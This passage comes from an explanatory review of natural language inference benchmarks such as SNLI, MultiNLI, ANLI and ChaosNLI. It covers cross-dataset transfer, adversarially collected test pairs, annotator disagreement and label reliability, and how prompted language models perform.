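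But this measure also reflects how hard each test is. MultiNLI is harder than SNLI even for models trained on it, so a model that moves from MultiNLI to SNLI gets an easier test, which hides part of the loss. It is fairer to keep the test the same and change only the training data:

loss = score after training on the test's own dataset − score after training on the other one

BERT loses 8.5 points on MultiNLI (84.0 − 75.5) and 10.0 points on SNLI (90.4 − 80.4). The other five models lose about 16 to 18 points on MultiNLI and about 20 to 22 on SNLI. By this measure, training on SNLI transfers slightly better than training on MultiNLI for all six models, though SNLI's larger training set may explain some of the difference.

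BERT lost only about half as much accuracy as the other models. ELMo's pretrained vectors and KIM's access to WordNet helped far less. KIM beat ESIM by 18 points on the pairs with one replaced word, but by only 2.5 on MultiNLI after training on SNLI. Not knowing how words are related therefore explains little of the loss.

### New subjects, different labels or missing ability?

A model trained on SNLI can do badly on a new dataset because the subject matter is unfamiliar, because the labels follow different rules, or because it can't make the inferences. MultiNLI and SICK help separate these causes, since MultiNLI covers different subjects with nearly the same label definitions as SNLI, while SICK covers similar subjects but applies different labeling rules.

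A change of topic alone seems to lower a model's accuracy very little. *Adversarial NLI*, by Yixin Nie and colleagues, reports that a RoBERTa trained on SNLI and MultiNLI scored 90.8 percent on the five MultiNLI genres in its training data and 90.6 percent on the other five. But the same project collected all ten genres, so this result doesn't show how a model does when more than the topic changes.

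BERT's 10-point drop on SNLI after training on MultiNLI probably has other causes as well. One of its errors has the premise "A person rolls down a hill riding a wagon as another watches" and the hypothesis "A person stares at an empty hill". The gold label is contradiction, but BERT predicted neutral, which is reasonable unless both sentences describe the same photograph. MultiNLI's writers also had to assume a shared event, but their premises seldom specified a scene as precisely as a photograph does. The words that give away the label may also differ between the two datasets, as Talman and Chatzikyriakidis suggest.

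**Different label rules** matter much more on SICK. BERT scored 56.9 percent, about what a model would get by always answering "neutral". Adding MultiNLI to its training data raised the score only to 59.1, so a lack of varied text is not the main problem. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis note that SICK uses "contradiction" in a narrower, more logical sense. For example, SICK labels a pair neutral when a cowboy rides a horse around a barrel in one sentence and a cowgirl does the same in the other.

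SNLI and MultiNLI label each pair as if both sentences describe the same event, so a cat sleeping on the bed and a dog sleeping on the bed count as a contradiction. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020) gives this example.

The labels in SICK don't follow its rule consistently, though. SICK labels a blond child going down a slide as contradicting a dark-haired child going down a slide, and a woman taking off a cloak as contradicting a woman putting one on. If the cowboy and the cowgirl can be two people, so can the two children and the two women. A model that applied one clear rule to all of these pairs would therefore get some of them wrong.

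The best explanation for some of the other errors is that the model could not make the inference. The SNLI-trained BERT answered neutral for "There is no one typing" and "Someone is typing on a keyboard", which contradict each other on any natural reading. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis print only five errors for each combination of model and datasets, too few to estimate how common such failures are.

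The low SICK scores are still weak evidence that the models lack the ability to infer. After further training on SICK, Bowman and colleagues' SNLI-trained LSTM beat a model trained on SICK alone, so it had evidently learned something useful from SNLI that the difference between the two datasets' labels had hidden. BERT's 8.5-point drop on MultiNLI is therefore a better measure of how well SNLI training transfers than its 57 percent on SICK.

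### Writing pairs to fool a model

Adversarial NLI, or ANLI, is a much harder test. Nie and colleagues collected it in three rounds, each aimed at a stronger model:

| Round | Target model | Target's training data | Source of premises | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT-large | SNLI and MultiNLI | Wikipedia | 1,000 |
| 2 | Several copies of RoBERTa-large | The same, plus FEVER and round 1 | Wikipedia | 1,000 |
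| 3 | Several copies of RoBERTa-large | The same, plus round 2 | Wikipedia, news, fiction, court and debate transcripts, how-to guides, RTE passages | 1,200 |

FEVER is a fact-checking dataset that pairs claims with evidence from Wikipedia. Using several copies of RoBERTa kept the writers from exploiting the quirks of just one.

Each worker saw a short passage and a target label, and wrote a hypothesis to fit the label. The target model immediately labeled the pair, and the worker saw the probability it assigned to each label. If the model was right, the worker tried again, up to five times in round 1 and ten times in later rounds. If it was wrong, the worker explained why the model might have made the mistake, and two other people labeled the pair. If they did not both agree with the worker, a third person voted.

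The development and test sets contain only pairs that the model misclassified and whose label at least two checkers confirmed. In one development pair, the passage contrasts melee weapons with weapons that work at a distance, and the hypothesis is "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat". The correct label is contradiction, but the model predicted entailment.

The checks were badly needed, because in rounds 2 and 3 the checkers sided with the writer in only about half the cases where the model's label differed from the writer's. In round 1, the labels differed on 29.7 percent of all submitted hypotheses, but the differences in which checkers confirmed the writer's label made up only 18.3 percent of submissions. The two figures were 16.6 and 8.1 percent in round 2, and 17.5 and 8.6 percent in round 3.

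### Scores by round

These are some of the results from *Adversarial NLI*. The last two rows are for RoBERTa trained and tested without the premise.

| Model | Training data | Round 1 (%) | Round 2 (%) | Round 3 (%) | SNLI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | SNLI, MultiNLI | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 | 91.3 |
| RoBERTa | SNLI, MultiNLI | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 | 92.6 |
| BERT | SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER, ANLI | 57.4 | 48.3 | 43.5 | 90.4 |
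| XLNet | SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER, ANLI | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 | 91.8 |
| RoBERTa | SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER, ANLI | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 92.6 |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | SNLI, MultiNLI | 33.1 | 29.4 | 32.2 | 71.8 |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER, ANLI | 49.7 | 46.3 | 42.8 | 71.4 |

The BERT in the first row was the target in round 1, so its score of zero in that round is by design. RoBERTa trained on the same data scores 92.6 percent on SNLI but averages 31.1 percent on ANLI, slightly below the 33 percent expected from guessing.

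The hypothesis-only model trained on SNLI and MultiNLI does no better than chance on ANLI, so the clues in those two datasets' hypotheses don't help there. But ANLI has its own clues, since the hypothesis-only RoBERTa scores between 43 and 50 percent after training on it.

On rounds 2 and 3, the RoBERTa given the premise beats the one given only the hypothesis by just 2.6 and 1.6 points, or 26 and 19 pairs. Nie and colleagues conclude that these test sets are too difficult for current models to do better than a hypothesis-only guess. However, the test sets exclude every pair that the target model, a RoBERTa given both sentences, labeled correctly. The premises that remain will tend to mislead a newly trained RoBERTa in the same way. The small advantage therefore doesn't show that premises are useless to RoBERTa in general.

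Unlike SNLI, ANLI also lets researchers test models on pairs from workers whose writing is absent from the training data. RoBERTa trained on all the data scored 49.7 percent on these pairs and 53.7 percent on the whole test set. The gaps for BERT and XLNet were 5.1 and 3.1 points. Nie and colleagues call the difference negligible and infer that models do not rely too much on individual writing styles.

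The unfamiliar workers' pairs do not appear to be harder in themselves, since RoBERTa without ANLI training scored about the same on both test sets, 31.4 and 31.1 percent. The gap appears only after training on the other workers' pairs, so models probably learn some of those workers' writing habits. SNLI test scores may be inflated in the same way, since the same person can have written both training and test pairs.

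Models transfer much better from ANLI to SNLI and MultiNLI than in the other direction. RoBERTa trained only on ANLI's 163,000 training pairs scored 83.5 percent on SNLI and 86.3 percent on MultiNLI's matched genres. This is partly because the SNLI and MultiNLI test sets include easy pairs, while ANLI's contain only pairs that fooled a model.

### From SNLI alone to ANLI

All the models in that table that trained on SNLI also trained on MultiNLI. Boufouss and colleagues trained their graph model, which reads triples instead of the sentences, on SNLI alone and tested it on ANLI. The copy they used scored 89.2 percent on SNLI but, without further training, 28.5, 33.0 and 32.8 percent on the three rounds of ANLI, no better than guessing.

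They report no such transfer score for a model that reads the text. Their text model, which uses the same pretrained network (Qwen3.5 with 0.8 billion parameters), scored 91.6 percent on SNLI. After training on ANLI, it scored 70.4, 57.2 and 55.3 percent, while the graph model scored 56.5, 46.2 and 46.3. The text results are from single runs, so a difference of a point or two from another model means little, but the ANLI gaps are probably too large to be chance.

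The graphs probably caused part of the transfer failure. "Since 1953" and "in 1953" look the same in them, for instance, and many ANLI pairs depend on dates. RoBERTa scored 47.6 percent on round 1 without ANLI training, which also suggests that a model with the full text can do much better than 28.5 percent, although RoBERTa was trained on MultiNLI as well.

Training the graph model further on ANLI lowered its SNLI score from 89.2 to 78.2 percent. Mixing SNLI pairs into the extra training kept the SNLI score at 88.7 percent and changed the model's score on each ANLI round by less than two points. The drop therefore came mostly from the model forgetting SNLI, not from a deep conflict between the two datasets. Adding about 600,000 pairs from MultiNLI and FEVER raised the ANLI scores by only 0.6 points on average, which suggests that the graph format limits the model more than a shortage of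 examples does.

### How much the selection lowers the scores

The strongest objection to using ANLI to measure ability is that its test pairs were selected from one model's mistakes. This selection greatly raises the error rate. In round 2, people tried to write hypotheses that the model would get wrong, and checkers confirmed that it did so on 8.1 percent of them. On the test set built from these errors, the RoBERTa model with the same training data scored 19.3 percent, so it got about four in five pairs wrong.

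The selection also affects some models more than others. BERT is weaker than RoBERTa on SNLI and MultiNLI, but without ANLI training it does better on rounds 2 and 3, which were written to fool RoBERTa. Phang and colleagues found that ANLI is harder for every model they tried, but also found signs that it is unfairly hard for the model it was written to fool. They warn that there are too few adversarial datasets to draw firm conclusions.

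Williams, Thrush and Kiela published a revised version of their analysis in 2022, which allows a rough estimate of the size of this effect. Williams, Thrush and Kiela, in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, compared five models fine-tuned on SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER and ANLI. These are their scores on ANLI's development sets:

| Model | Round 1, aimed at BERT (%) | Round 2, aimed at RoBERTa (%) | Round 3, aimed at RoBERTa (%) |
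|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 74 | 51 | 46 |
| BART | 74 | 52 | 50 |
| XLNet | 74 | 52 | 51 |
| ELECTRA | 67 | 54 | 55 |
| ALBERT | 76 | 57 | 57 |

RoBERTa ties with BART and XLNet on round 1 but trails them by 4 and 5 points on round 3. Between the same rounds, it loses 9 points relative to ALBERT and 16 relative to ELECTRA. Round 3 also introduced new kinds of text, so not all of this is due to the selection, but being the target may well have lowered RoBERTa's score by several points.

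However, even the models that ANLI's writers never tested their examples on score far below 90 percent. One reason is that different models tend to make the same mistakes. These five models' answers correlate with one another at 0.54 to 0.65, but with the gold labels at only 0.36 to 0.47. ALBERT is therefore likely to mislabel a pair that RoBERTa mislabels, whether because the inference is hard or because both were trained on the same four datasets.

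### Is ANLI's mix of questions too strange?

The other main objection is that people trying to fool a model don't write ordinary sentences. To find out what ANLI contains, a linguist on the Williams, Thrush and Kiela project went through all 3,200 development pairs and marked which kinds of inference a person would need for the right answer. This took several hundred hours. A pair can need more than one kind:

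| Kind of inference | Round 1 (%) | Round 2 (%) | Round 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, including dates and ages | 40.8 | 38.5 | 20.3 |
| Basic: word relations, negation, "and", comparisons | 31.4 | 41.2 | 50.2 |
| Reference: who or what a word or name refers to | 24.5 | 29.4 | 27.5 |
| Tricky: grammar, implied meaning, wordplay | 29.5 | 29.1 | 25.6 |
| Outside knowledge and plausibility | 58.4 | 62.7 | 63.9 |

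ANLI's examples are unlike SNLI's. Its premises average 56 words, compared with 14 in SNLI, and Nie and colleagues found numbers in 30 percent of the hypotheses from round 1 but only 4 percent of SNLI's. Some pairs are also odd. One passage describes a 2004 horror film and mentions the 1978 film it remade, and the hypothesis is "Toolbox Murders is both 41 years old and 15 years old". The pair is labeled entailment, which was correct only in 2019, when the two films were those ages.

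The target model's weaknesses and the source of the premises both shape this mix. Williams, Thrush and Kiela suggest that numbers became less common because later targets had learned from round 1. But the share fell by only 2.3 points in round 2, which could easily be chance with 1,000 pairs per round. The large fall came in round 3, which also introduced the new sources. Numbers matter in 40 percent of the pairs based on Wikipedia, whose articles often open with dates, but in only 3.5 percent of those based on fiction. The change in sources therefore explains the fall better than what the targets had learned.

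The mix of examples in ANLI also affects what models learn from it. Nie and colleagues report that adding ANLI to RoBERTa's training data raised its score on Naik and colleagues' test of numerical reasoning from 62 to 81 percent. Its scores on the same group's negation and word-overlap tests changed by less than a percentage point.

The unusual mix explains little of the low scores, though. ALBERT, the best of the five models, gives the right label an average probability of 0.64 on pairs that involve numbers, 0.63 on basic ones, 0.61 on reference and on outside knowledge, and 0.56 on tricky ones. Changing the proportions of these five kinds while keeping ANLI's own pairs would leave the average roughly between 0.56 and 0.64. ANLI is hard because of the particular examples of each kind it contains, which are a result of the selection. Bad labels don't explain much either, since the linguist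 disagreed with the gold label on only about 3 percent of pairs.

SNLI's mix of examples isn't typical of ordinary language either. Only about 1 percent of its hypotheses contain a negation, compared with 16 percent of MultiNLI's. If ANLI's unusual mix disqualifies it as a measure of inference in general, SNLI is disqualified for the same reason.

### What the objections leave standing

An ANLI score doesn't measure how often a model would be wrong about ordinary text, because the test sets leave out everything the target model got right. But it shows that people can readily find inferences that other people confirm and that models above 90 percent on SNLI get wrong. Workers needed 3.4 attempts on average to find one in round 1, and 6.4 in later rounds. Models other than the target also get many of these inferences wrong.

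ANLI also reveals differences between models that ordinary test sets barely show. Hosseini, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *A Synthetic Data Approach for Domain Generalization of NLI Models*, trained three sizes of T5, a pretrained transformer that ANLI's writers never faced. They did not use SNLI, but MultiNLI's similar instructions make it a reasonable substitute:

| T5 size (parameters) | MultiNLI-trained: MultiNLI (%) | MultiNLI-trained: ANLI (%) | ANLI-trained: ANLI (%) | ANLI-trained: MultiNLI (%) |
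|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 83.4 | 31.3 | 48.3 | 70.4 |
| 770 million | 90.8 | 40.2 | 63.6 | 86.9 |
| 11 billion | 92.1 | 55.4 | 73.4 | 90.0 |

All three models trained on MultiNLI do far worse on ANLI than on MultiNLI, but the largest scores well above chance without training on any ANLI pairs. Fine-tuning on ordinary inference data can therefore transfer to adversarial questions if the pretrained network is good enough.

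The two larger models trained on MultiNLI differ by only 1.3 points on MultiNLI but by 15.2 points on ANLI. The smaller of the two is closer in size to the RoBERTa model that ANLI's writers targeted and may make more of the same mistakes, which would exaggerate the gap on ANLI. Even so, two models can both score above 90 percent on an ordinary test while one does much better on difficult inferences.

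## How reliable the labels are

Each gold label in SNLI's development and test sets comes from five votes, including one by the pair's author. These votes often split, so a model may lose points for a reasonable answer or gain them for a wrong one.

### How often the five voters agreed

Bowman and colleagues report these figures for the 56,951 pairs that went through the vote:

| Measure | Percent |
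|---|---|
| All five votes agree | 58.3 |
| A single vote matches the gold label | 89.0 |
| The gold label matches the author's label | 91.2 |
| The gold label differs from the author's label | 6.8 |
| No label has three votes, so there is no gold label | 2.0 |

Most training pairs have only the label given by the person who wrote the hypothesis. If these pairs resemble the ones that other annotators checked, a majority of annotators would choose a different label for about 7 percent of them.

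The paper also gives Fleiss' kappa, which measures how much more often people agree than they would by chance:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the probability that two votes on the same pair agree, and Pₑ is the probability that they would agree if people chose labels at random in the same overall proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For SNLI it is 0.70. The three labels are about equally common, so Pₑ is about 1/3. P is therefore about 1/3 + 0.70 × 2/3 = 0.80, which means two people gave a pair the same label about four times in five.

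People agreed least on the neutral label. Its kappa is 0.60, compared with 0.72 for entailment and 0.77 for contradiction, with each kappa treating the other two labels as one. This is probably because neutral borders on both of the others. People can differ over how likely a detail must be to count as true, and how unlikely it must be to count as false. For example, given the premise "A smiling costumed woman is holding an umbrella" and the hypothesis that a happy woman in a fairy costume holds an umbrella, three people voted neutral, one entailment and one contradiction.

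### A fairer figure for one person

Researchers have measured human performance by how often a single annotator's vote matches the gold label. *DR-BiLSTM* (2018) reports a rate of 87.7 percent on SNLI's test set and notes that recent models had surpassed it.

Comparing a person's label with the gold label overstates their agreement, because their own vote helped choose the gold label. In a three-to-two split, any of the three winning voters could have changed the result. A fairer method is to compare each person's label with the most common label among the other four, counting a tie as half a match.

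Bowman and colleagues don't report how many pairs split four to one or three to two, but their other figures allow an estimate. Suppose the 89.0 percent covers only pairs with a gold label. Of those, 58.3 / 98.0 = 59.5 percent are unanimous. Write a for the share with four matching votes and b for the share with three. Then

a + b = 0.405

0.595 + 0.8a + 0.6b = 0.890

which gives a = 0.26 and b = 0.145. The two ways of scoring a person compare as follows:

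| Split | Estimated share of pairs (%) | Votes matching the gold label | Votes matching the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five to none | 59.5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Four to one | 26 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Three to two | 14.5 | 3 of 5 | 1.5 of 5 |

In a three-to-two split, each of the three winners faces a two-two tie among the others, which counts as half, and the two losers face a majority against them. The average is

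0.595 × 1 + 0.26 × 0.8 + 0.145 × 0.3 ≈ 0.85

One person agrees with the other four about 85 percent of the time. This is an estimate, not a published result, but two other figures support it. The estimated vote splits imply a kappa of about 0.69, close to the reported 0.70. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) reports 1,514 development pairs whose gold label had exactly three of the five votes, which is 15.4 percent of the pairs with a gold label, compared with the estimated 14.5 percent.

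The calculation ignores pairs on which three people agree and the other two choose different labels from each other. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) reports five new votes on each of 225 SNLI pairs, and 9 of the 48 pairs with a three-vote majority split this way. The same proportion here would raise the estimate by less than a point.

### What larger groups think

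Five votes are too few to distinguish a careless answer from a real difference of opinion. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski therefore asked about 50 people to judge each of 500 pairs by moving a slider between "definitely not true" and "definitely true". Of these pairs, 100 came from SNLI's training set and the rest from four other datasets. After removing unreliable raters and unusable pairs, they had 496 pairs left, with an average of 39 ratings each.

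If people differed only through random error around one right answer, the ratings for a pair should form a single bell curve. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski fitted a single curve and a mixture of curves to most of each pair's ratings, and tested how well each model predicted ten ratings they had held back. One curve was enough for most pairs, but about 20 percent had a second curve with more than a fifth of the total weight, and the extra curves generally helped predict the held-back ratings. Collecting more votes on those pairs makes the split clearer but doesn't remove it.

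In a separate experiment with sentences from Wikipedia, people disagreed more when they saw more context. The variance of their ratings rose from 0.34 for single words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for whole paragraphs. This seems to count against the explanation that people disagree because a single sentence leaves out too much, but Pavlick and Kwiatkowski call the result exploratory, since longer texts also take more effort to read.

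Riedler and colleagues had the same people label 225 SNLI pairs twice, first with the caption and later with the photograph it describes. Votes were unanimous on 105 pairs with the caption and on 92 with the photograph. All the pairs were originally labeled neutral, and the researchers picked them so that the photograph would often change the answer, so the numbers don't describe SNLI in general. Still, seeing the photograph did not settle most of the disagreements. The voters were also fairly confident, averaging 5.4 on a six-point scale for unanimous pairs and 4.7 for pairs that split three to two.

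The largest relabeling effort is ChaosNLI, for which Nie and colleagues collected 100 new labels per item. Its SNLI part consists of the 1,514 development pairs whose majority label had only three of five votes. They chose these pairs for their low agreement, so results on ChaosNLI are weak evidence about typical SNLI pairs. To keep out careless workers, they gave applicants a test of five easy questions, which 40 percent failed, and mixed more easy questions into the work.

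The most common of the 100 new labels differed from the gold label on 378 of the 1,514 pairs (25 percent). In one of these pairs, the premise describes a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is "A woman is listening to music". Three of the original five voters chose entailment, but 93 of the 100 new ones chose neutral, presumably because people can wear headphones with nothing playing. On another pair, about whether a person gliding with a huge parachute is "falling to safety", the new votes split evenly between entailment and neutral.

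Counting the author's vote makes outcomes like the headphones label more likely. If the author intended entailment, only two of the four checkers had to agree. If each checker independently had a 7 percent chance of choosing entailment, at least two would do so about 2.7 percent of the time. With five independent voters, each with the same 7 percent chance, at least three would choose it only 0.3 percent of the time.

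Nie and colleagues also had a separate group of 100 people label 200 of the SNLI pairs. This group's most common label matched the first group's on 94 percent of them, but matched SNLI's gold label on only 77.5 percent. So on closely split pairs, five votes are a poor guide to what most people think. Some of the difference may come from the instructions. In the shortened version Nie and colleagues print, annotators judge whether a statement is definitely correct or incorrect given a context, with no mention of a photograph. People who did not assume that both sentences described the same scene would choose contradiction less often.

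### Mistakes and defensible disagreement

A split vote can include both mistakes and well-reasoned answers. SNLI has some clear mistakes, including the mislabeled pairs that filtering tends to keep. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate mistakes from reasonable disagreement by asking people to reconsider their own answers. The study used 500 MultiNLI pairs from ChaosNLI and none from SNLI, so its method is more relevant here than its exact rates.

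Four annotators gave each pair one or more labels, with a one-sentence reason for each. At least a month later, they judged whether each reason made sense, including their own, without seeing who had written it. Weber-Genzel and colleagues counted a label as an error if everyone who had given it now rejected their own reasons for it.

In one example, the premise is that newspaper preprints might be priced "as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the hypothesis is that they can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose neutral, one chose entailment and one chose contradiction. On reflection, the last two rejected their own reasons, which left neutral, since you can't work out the highest price from the lowest.

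The annotators gave 878 different labels across the 500 pairs, counting each label once per pair. When they reconsidered, they rejected 129 of these (14.7 percent) as errors. The remaining 749 labels averaged 1.5 per pair, so some pairs still had more than one right answer. Both the error rate and the average would probably be lower for ordinary pairs, since these came from ChaosNLI, which consists of pairs people had already disagreed about.

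The definition of an error is debatable because the annotators read one another's reasons before judging their own, which may have led some to give up a defensible answer. In the preprint example, two other annotators accepted the reason for contradiction that its writer rejected. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) instead uses the two rounds of judgments to estimate how difficult each pair is and how the annotators consistently differ.

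Unpopular answers are often defensible too. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the 878 labels by how many of ChaosNLI's 100 voters had chosen them. Only 35 of the 100 labels with the fewest votes were errors. For each of the other 65, at least one annotator who had given the label still stood by a reason for it.

Difficult logic doesn't seem to cause much of the disagreement. Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, used a program to mark words such as "not", "every" and "most" in ChaosNLI's SNLI and MultiNLI pairs. These words and related features explained only a few percent of the variation in how much people disagreed. The headphones pair contains none of them. People disagree about how much the ordinary situation in that pair implies, and a rule about grammar can't easily settle that.

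### What a model at 93 percent has learned

On the estimate above, a model that scores 93 percent on SNLI agrees with the gold label about eight percentage points more often than one person agrees with four others. This doesn't make the model better than people at inference, because a majority vote cancels out many individual mistakes, and a model trained on labels from about 2,500 people can learn the typical answer without repeating each person's mistakes.

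Suppose every annotator knows the right answer but clicks the wrong label on a random 10 percent of pairs. The majority label from five annotators would then be right on more than 99 percent of pairs. A model that always gave the right answer would match the majority that often, while a single annotator would match it only about 90 percent of the time. We should therefore expect a model that has learned the right answers to score higher than an individual annotator.

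But voters also share mistakes, such as assuming that somebody in headphones must be listening to music. If most voters jumped to an unsupported conclusion on 3 percent of pairs and were right on all the others, a perfectly careful model would score 97 percent, while a model that had learned to jump to the same conclusions would score 100. So near the top of the scale, a model can score higher by copying people's mistakes.

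The label that the hypothesis's author intended matches the gold label in 91.2 / 98.0 = 93.1 percent of pairs that have a gold label. A model that always recovered the intended label would therefore score about 93 percent, even if it never checked whether the hypothesis fit that label. The give-away words in hypotheses are clues to the intended label. They are far too weak to get a model to 93 percent alone, but they can help on pairs where the two sentences leave some doubt.

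Some evidence suggests that models learn more than the noise in the labels. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski had a larger group of people relabel 100 SNLI pairs. An SNLI-trained BERT matched the new majority label on 83 percent of them, while the original labels, the kind BERT had trained on, matched it on only 79 percent. That difference is four pairs and could easily be chance. The original labels may also have matched less often partly because the new raters used a slider. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski counted any rating in the top third as entailment, whereas the workers who wrote SNLI's entailment examples had to write something definitely true.

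ChaosNLI gives only weak evidence for the same conclusion about SNLI. RoBERTa, trained on SNLI and MultiNLI, matched the old gold label on 74.9 percent of ChaosNLI's SNLI pairs and the new majority label on 78.7 percent. However, the most common label makes up 53.7 percent of the new majority labels and only 44.7 percent of the old gold labels, so the new ones are easier to guess. On the MultiNLI pairs, RoBERTa agreed with the old labels 67.4 percent of the time and with the new ones 63.5 percent.

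RoBERTa's answer differed from the gold label on about 380 of the 1,514 pairs with only three matching votes. In Le Bras and colleagues' experiments, another copy of RoBERTa made about 730 errors on the whole development set. If the two copies perform similarly, about half of RoBERTa's errors fall on these closely split pairs, which make up 15 percent of the set, and it is right on roughly 96 percent of the others.

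A model that scores 93 percent has probably learned both which labels are correct and how most annotators tend to label. When four or five annotators agree on a pair, their label is usually correct, and the model matches it on nearly all such pairs. On closely split pairs, the score doesn't show whether the model is judging correctly or predicting the majority's choice.

The 378 changed labels make up 3.8 percent of the development set, so a model that always agreed with the 100-person majority would score at most about 96 percent there. It could score lower, because Nie and colleagues did not relabel the other pairs. The test set went through the same five-person vote and probably has a similar limit. The best published score, 94.7 percent, is already close to that limit.

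### Predicting how opinion splits

Nie and colleagues argue that researchers should compare a model's probabilities with the whole spread of human answers, not just check its top answer against the majority. A common measure for this is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Write p for the shares of people who chose each label, q for the model's probabilities, and m for the average of the two. Then

JSD = ½ Σ p ln(p / m) + ½ Σ q ln(q / m)

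where each sum runs over the three labels, and a label with a share of zero adds nothing.

Take the parachute pair, on which people split evenly between entailment and neutral, and imagine a model that gives entailment 90 percent:

| Label | People (p) | Model (q) | Average (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Neutral | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Contradiction | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sum for people is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.3) ≈ 0.087. The sum for the model is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.3) ≈ 0.116. The divergence is the average of the two, about 0.10. It would be 0 if the two distributions were identical and ln 2 ≈ 0.69 if they had no label in common. A model that gave entailment 60 percent and neutral 40 percent would have a divergence of only 0.005. Both models choose entailment, so they get the same accuracy score.

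Nie and colleagues report the square root of this number, called the Jensen-Shannon distance. On ChaosNLI's SNLI pairs, the distance between two groups of 100 people was 0.06. Fine-tuned models, including BERT and RoBERTa, were 0.22 to 0.24 away from people, and a model that gave every label a probability of one third would have been 0.38 away. On the MultiNLI pairs, none of the fine-tuned models came closer to people than a model that gave equal thirds. This isn't surprising, because training on one label per pair rewards a model for putting all its probability on that label. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) found that larger Llama and Mistral language models get closer to the human distributions, but remain much further from them than two groups of people are from each other.

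A model that writes out its reasoning might do better if it considered several readings of a pair. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested seven open reasoning models of roughly 20 to 70 billion parameters on ChaosNLI. Reasoning raised their accuracy on the SNLI pairs from a range of 54.5 to 76.6 percent to a range of 75.0 to 77.8 percent, about the same as the fine-tuned RoBERTa's 78.7. It also moved the probabilities slightly closer to the human distributions for six of the seven models.

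Chen and colleagues then gave each model the reasoning that the other models had written. On the SNLI pairs, the reasoning text accounted for 98.6 percent of the variation in accuracy, and the model reading it accounted for almost none. For how closely the models' probabilities matched the distribution of human labels, the model accounted for 67.7 percent of the variation and the text for 22.2 percent. They conclude that written reasoning determines the top answer but has little effect on the probabilities of the alternatives.

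The accuracy result is less impressive than it sounds, because the reasoning usually ends by stating the answer, so a model only has to repeat it. When Chen and colleagues cut off the last tenth of the reasoning, the share of the variation in accuracy that it explained fell from 98.6 to 43.9 percent.

The result for distributions depends heavily on how Chen and colleagues calculated the probabilities. A model produces a raw score for each of the three possible answers, and these scores were typically above 10. The researchers divided each score by the sum of the three, which can make a confident model look almost undecided. For scores of 20, 18 and 16, their method gives probabilities of 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30, whereas the usual softmax formula gives 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02.

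Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis with softmax on the MultiNLI pairs and found a similar pattern, but they used a temperature of 10, which makes the probabilities more even. At that temperature, the same three scores become 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27. The models' reported values on SNLI before reasoning, 0.12 to 0.15, are also close to what equal thirds would produce. Nie and colleagues' distance of 0.38 for equal thirds corresponds to a divergence of about 0.15. Chen and colleagues' formula includes the square root that turns a divergence into a distance, but their values are so small that they look like divergences without it. The study is therefore weak evidence about how well reasoning models represent human disagreement.

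## How language models do without SNLI training

Nearly all the models in the earlier sections were trained on SNLI or a similar dataset. A large language model can also attempt the task from a prompt that explains the three labels. Researchers call this zero-shot prompting if the prompt has no solved examples and few-shot prompting if it has some. A few examples can't teach a model that "sleeping" usually marks a contradiction, so a high prompted score probably depends less on SNLI's word patterns than a fine-tuned model's score does.

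Proebsting and Poliak found that when language models write hypotheses, they have much the same habits as SNLI's workers. A model may therefore link certain words to false captions without any SNLI training, and those links may account for part of its prompted score. A low prompted score is also hard to interpret, because the model may not know that both sentences are supposed to describe the same photograph.

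### Six base models and five tests

Madaan and colleagues tested six models released in 2023 and 2024: Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, Mistral 7B, and two larger Mixtral models. All were base models, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. The tests were SNLI, MultiNLI, HANS, ANLI's third round and αNLI, where the task is to choose which of two explanations better connects two moments in a story. Each prompt listed the possible answers as lettered choices, and the model's answer was the letter it gave the highest probability.

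Without examples, all six models did poorly on every test except αNLI. One solved example raised accuracy sharply, a fourth or fifth added little, and the gains stopped at around ten. A single example is unlikely to give a model the ability to infer, so the example probably showed the model what kind of answer to give. Zero-shot scores are therefore weak evidence of whether a base model can infer.

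In 2026, Boufouss and colleagues reported that their small base model scored 34.3 percent on SNLI before fine-tuning, and concluded that all of its later competence came from fine-tuning. But a model that always answers "entailment" also scores 34.3 percent, and the base model's score stayed the same when graphs replaced the sentences, so it may have given every pair the same label. If so, it couldn't use the question format, but pretraining may still have taught it something useful.

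When given examples, Madaan and colleagues' best models reached 80 to 90 percent on some of the tests, but none passed 70 percent on ANLI. Larger models clearly beat smaller ones on every test except αNLI, where the 70-billion-parameter Llama matched the largest model at about 85 percent.

They also pretrained two new Llama-style models on 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and tested them during training. The 70-billion-parameter model overtook a fine-tuned BERT on ANLI and αNLI after about 500 billion tokens, while the 8-billion-parameter model never rose above chance on SNLI, MultiNLI or HANS. They measured how steadily accuracy grew by its rank correlation with training time, which is 1 if accuracy never falls. On SNLI, the correlation was 0.64 for the larger model and 0.05 for the smaller.

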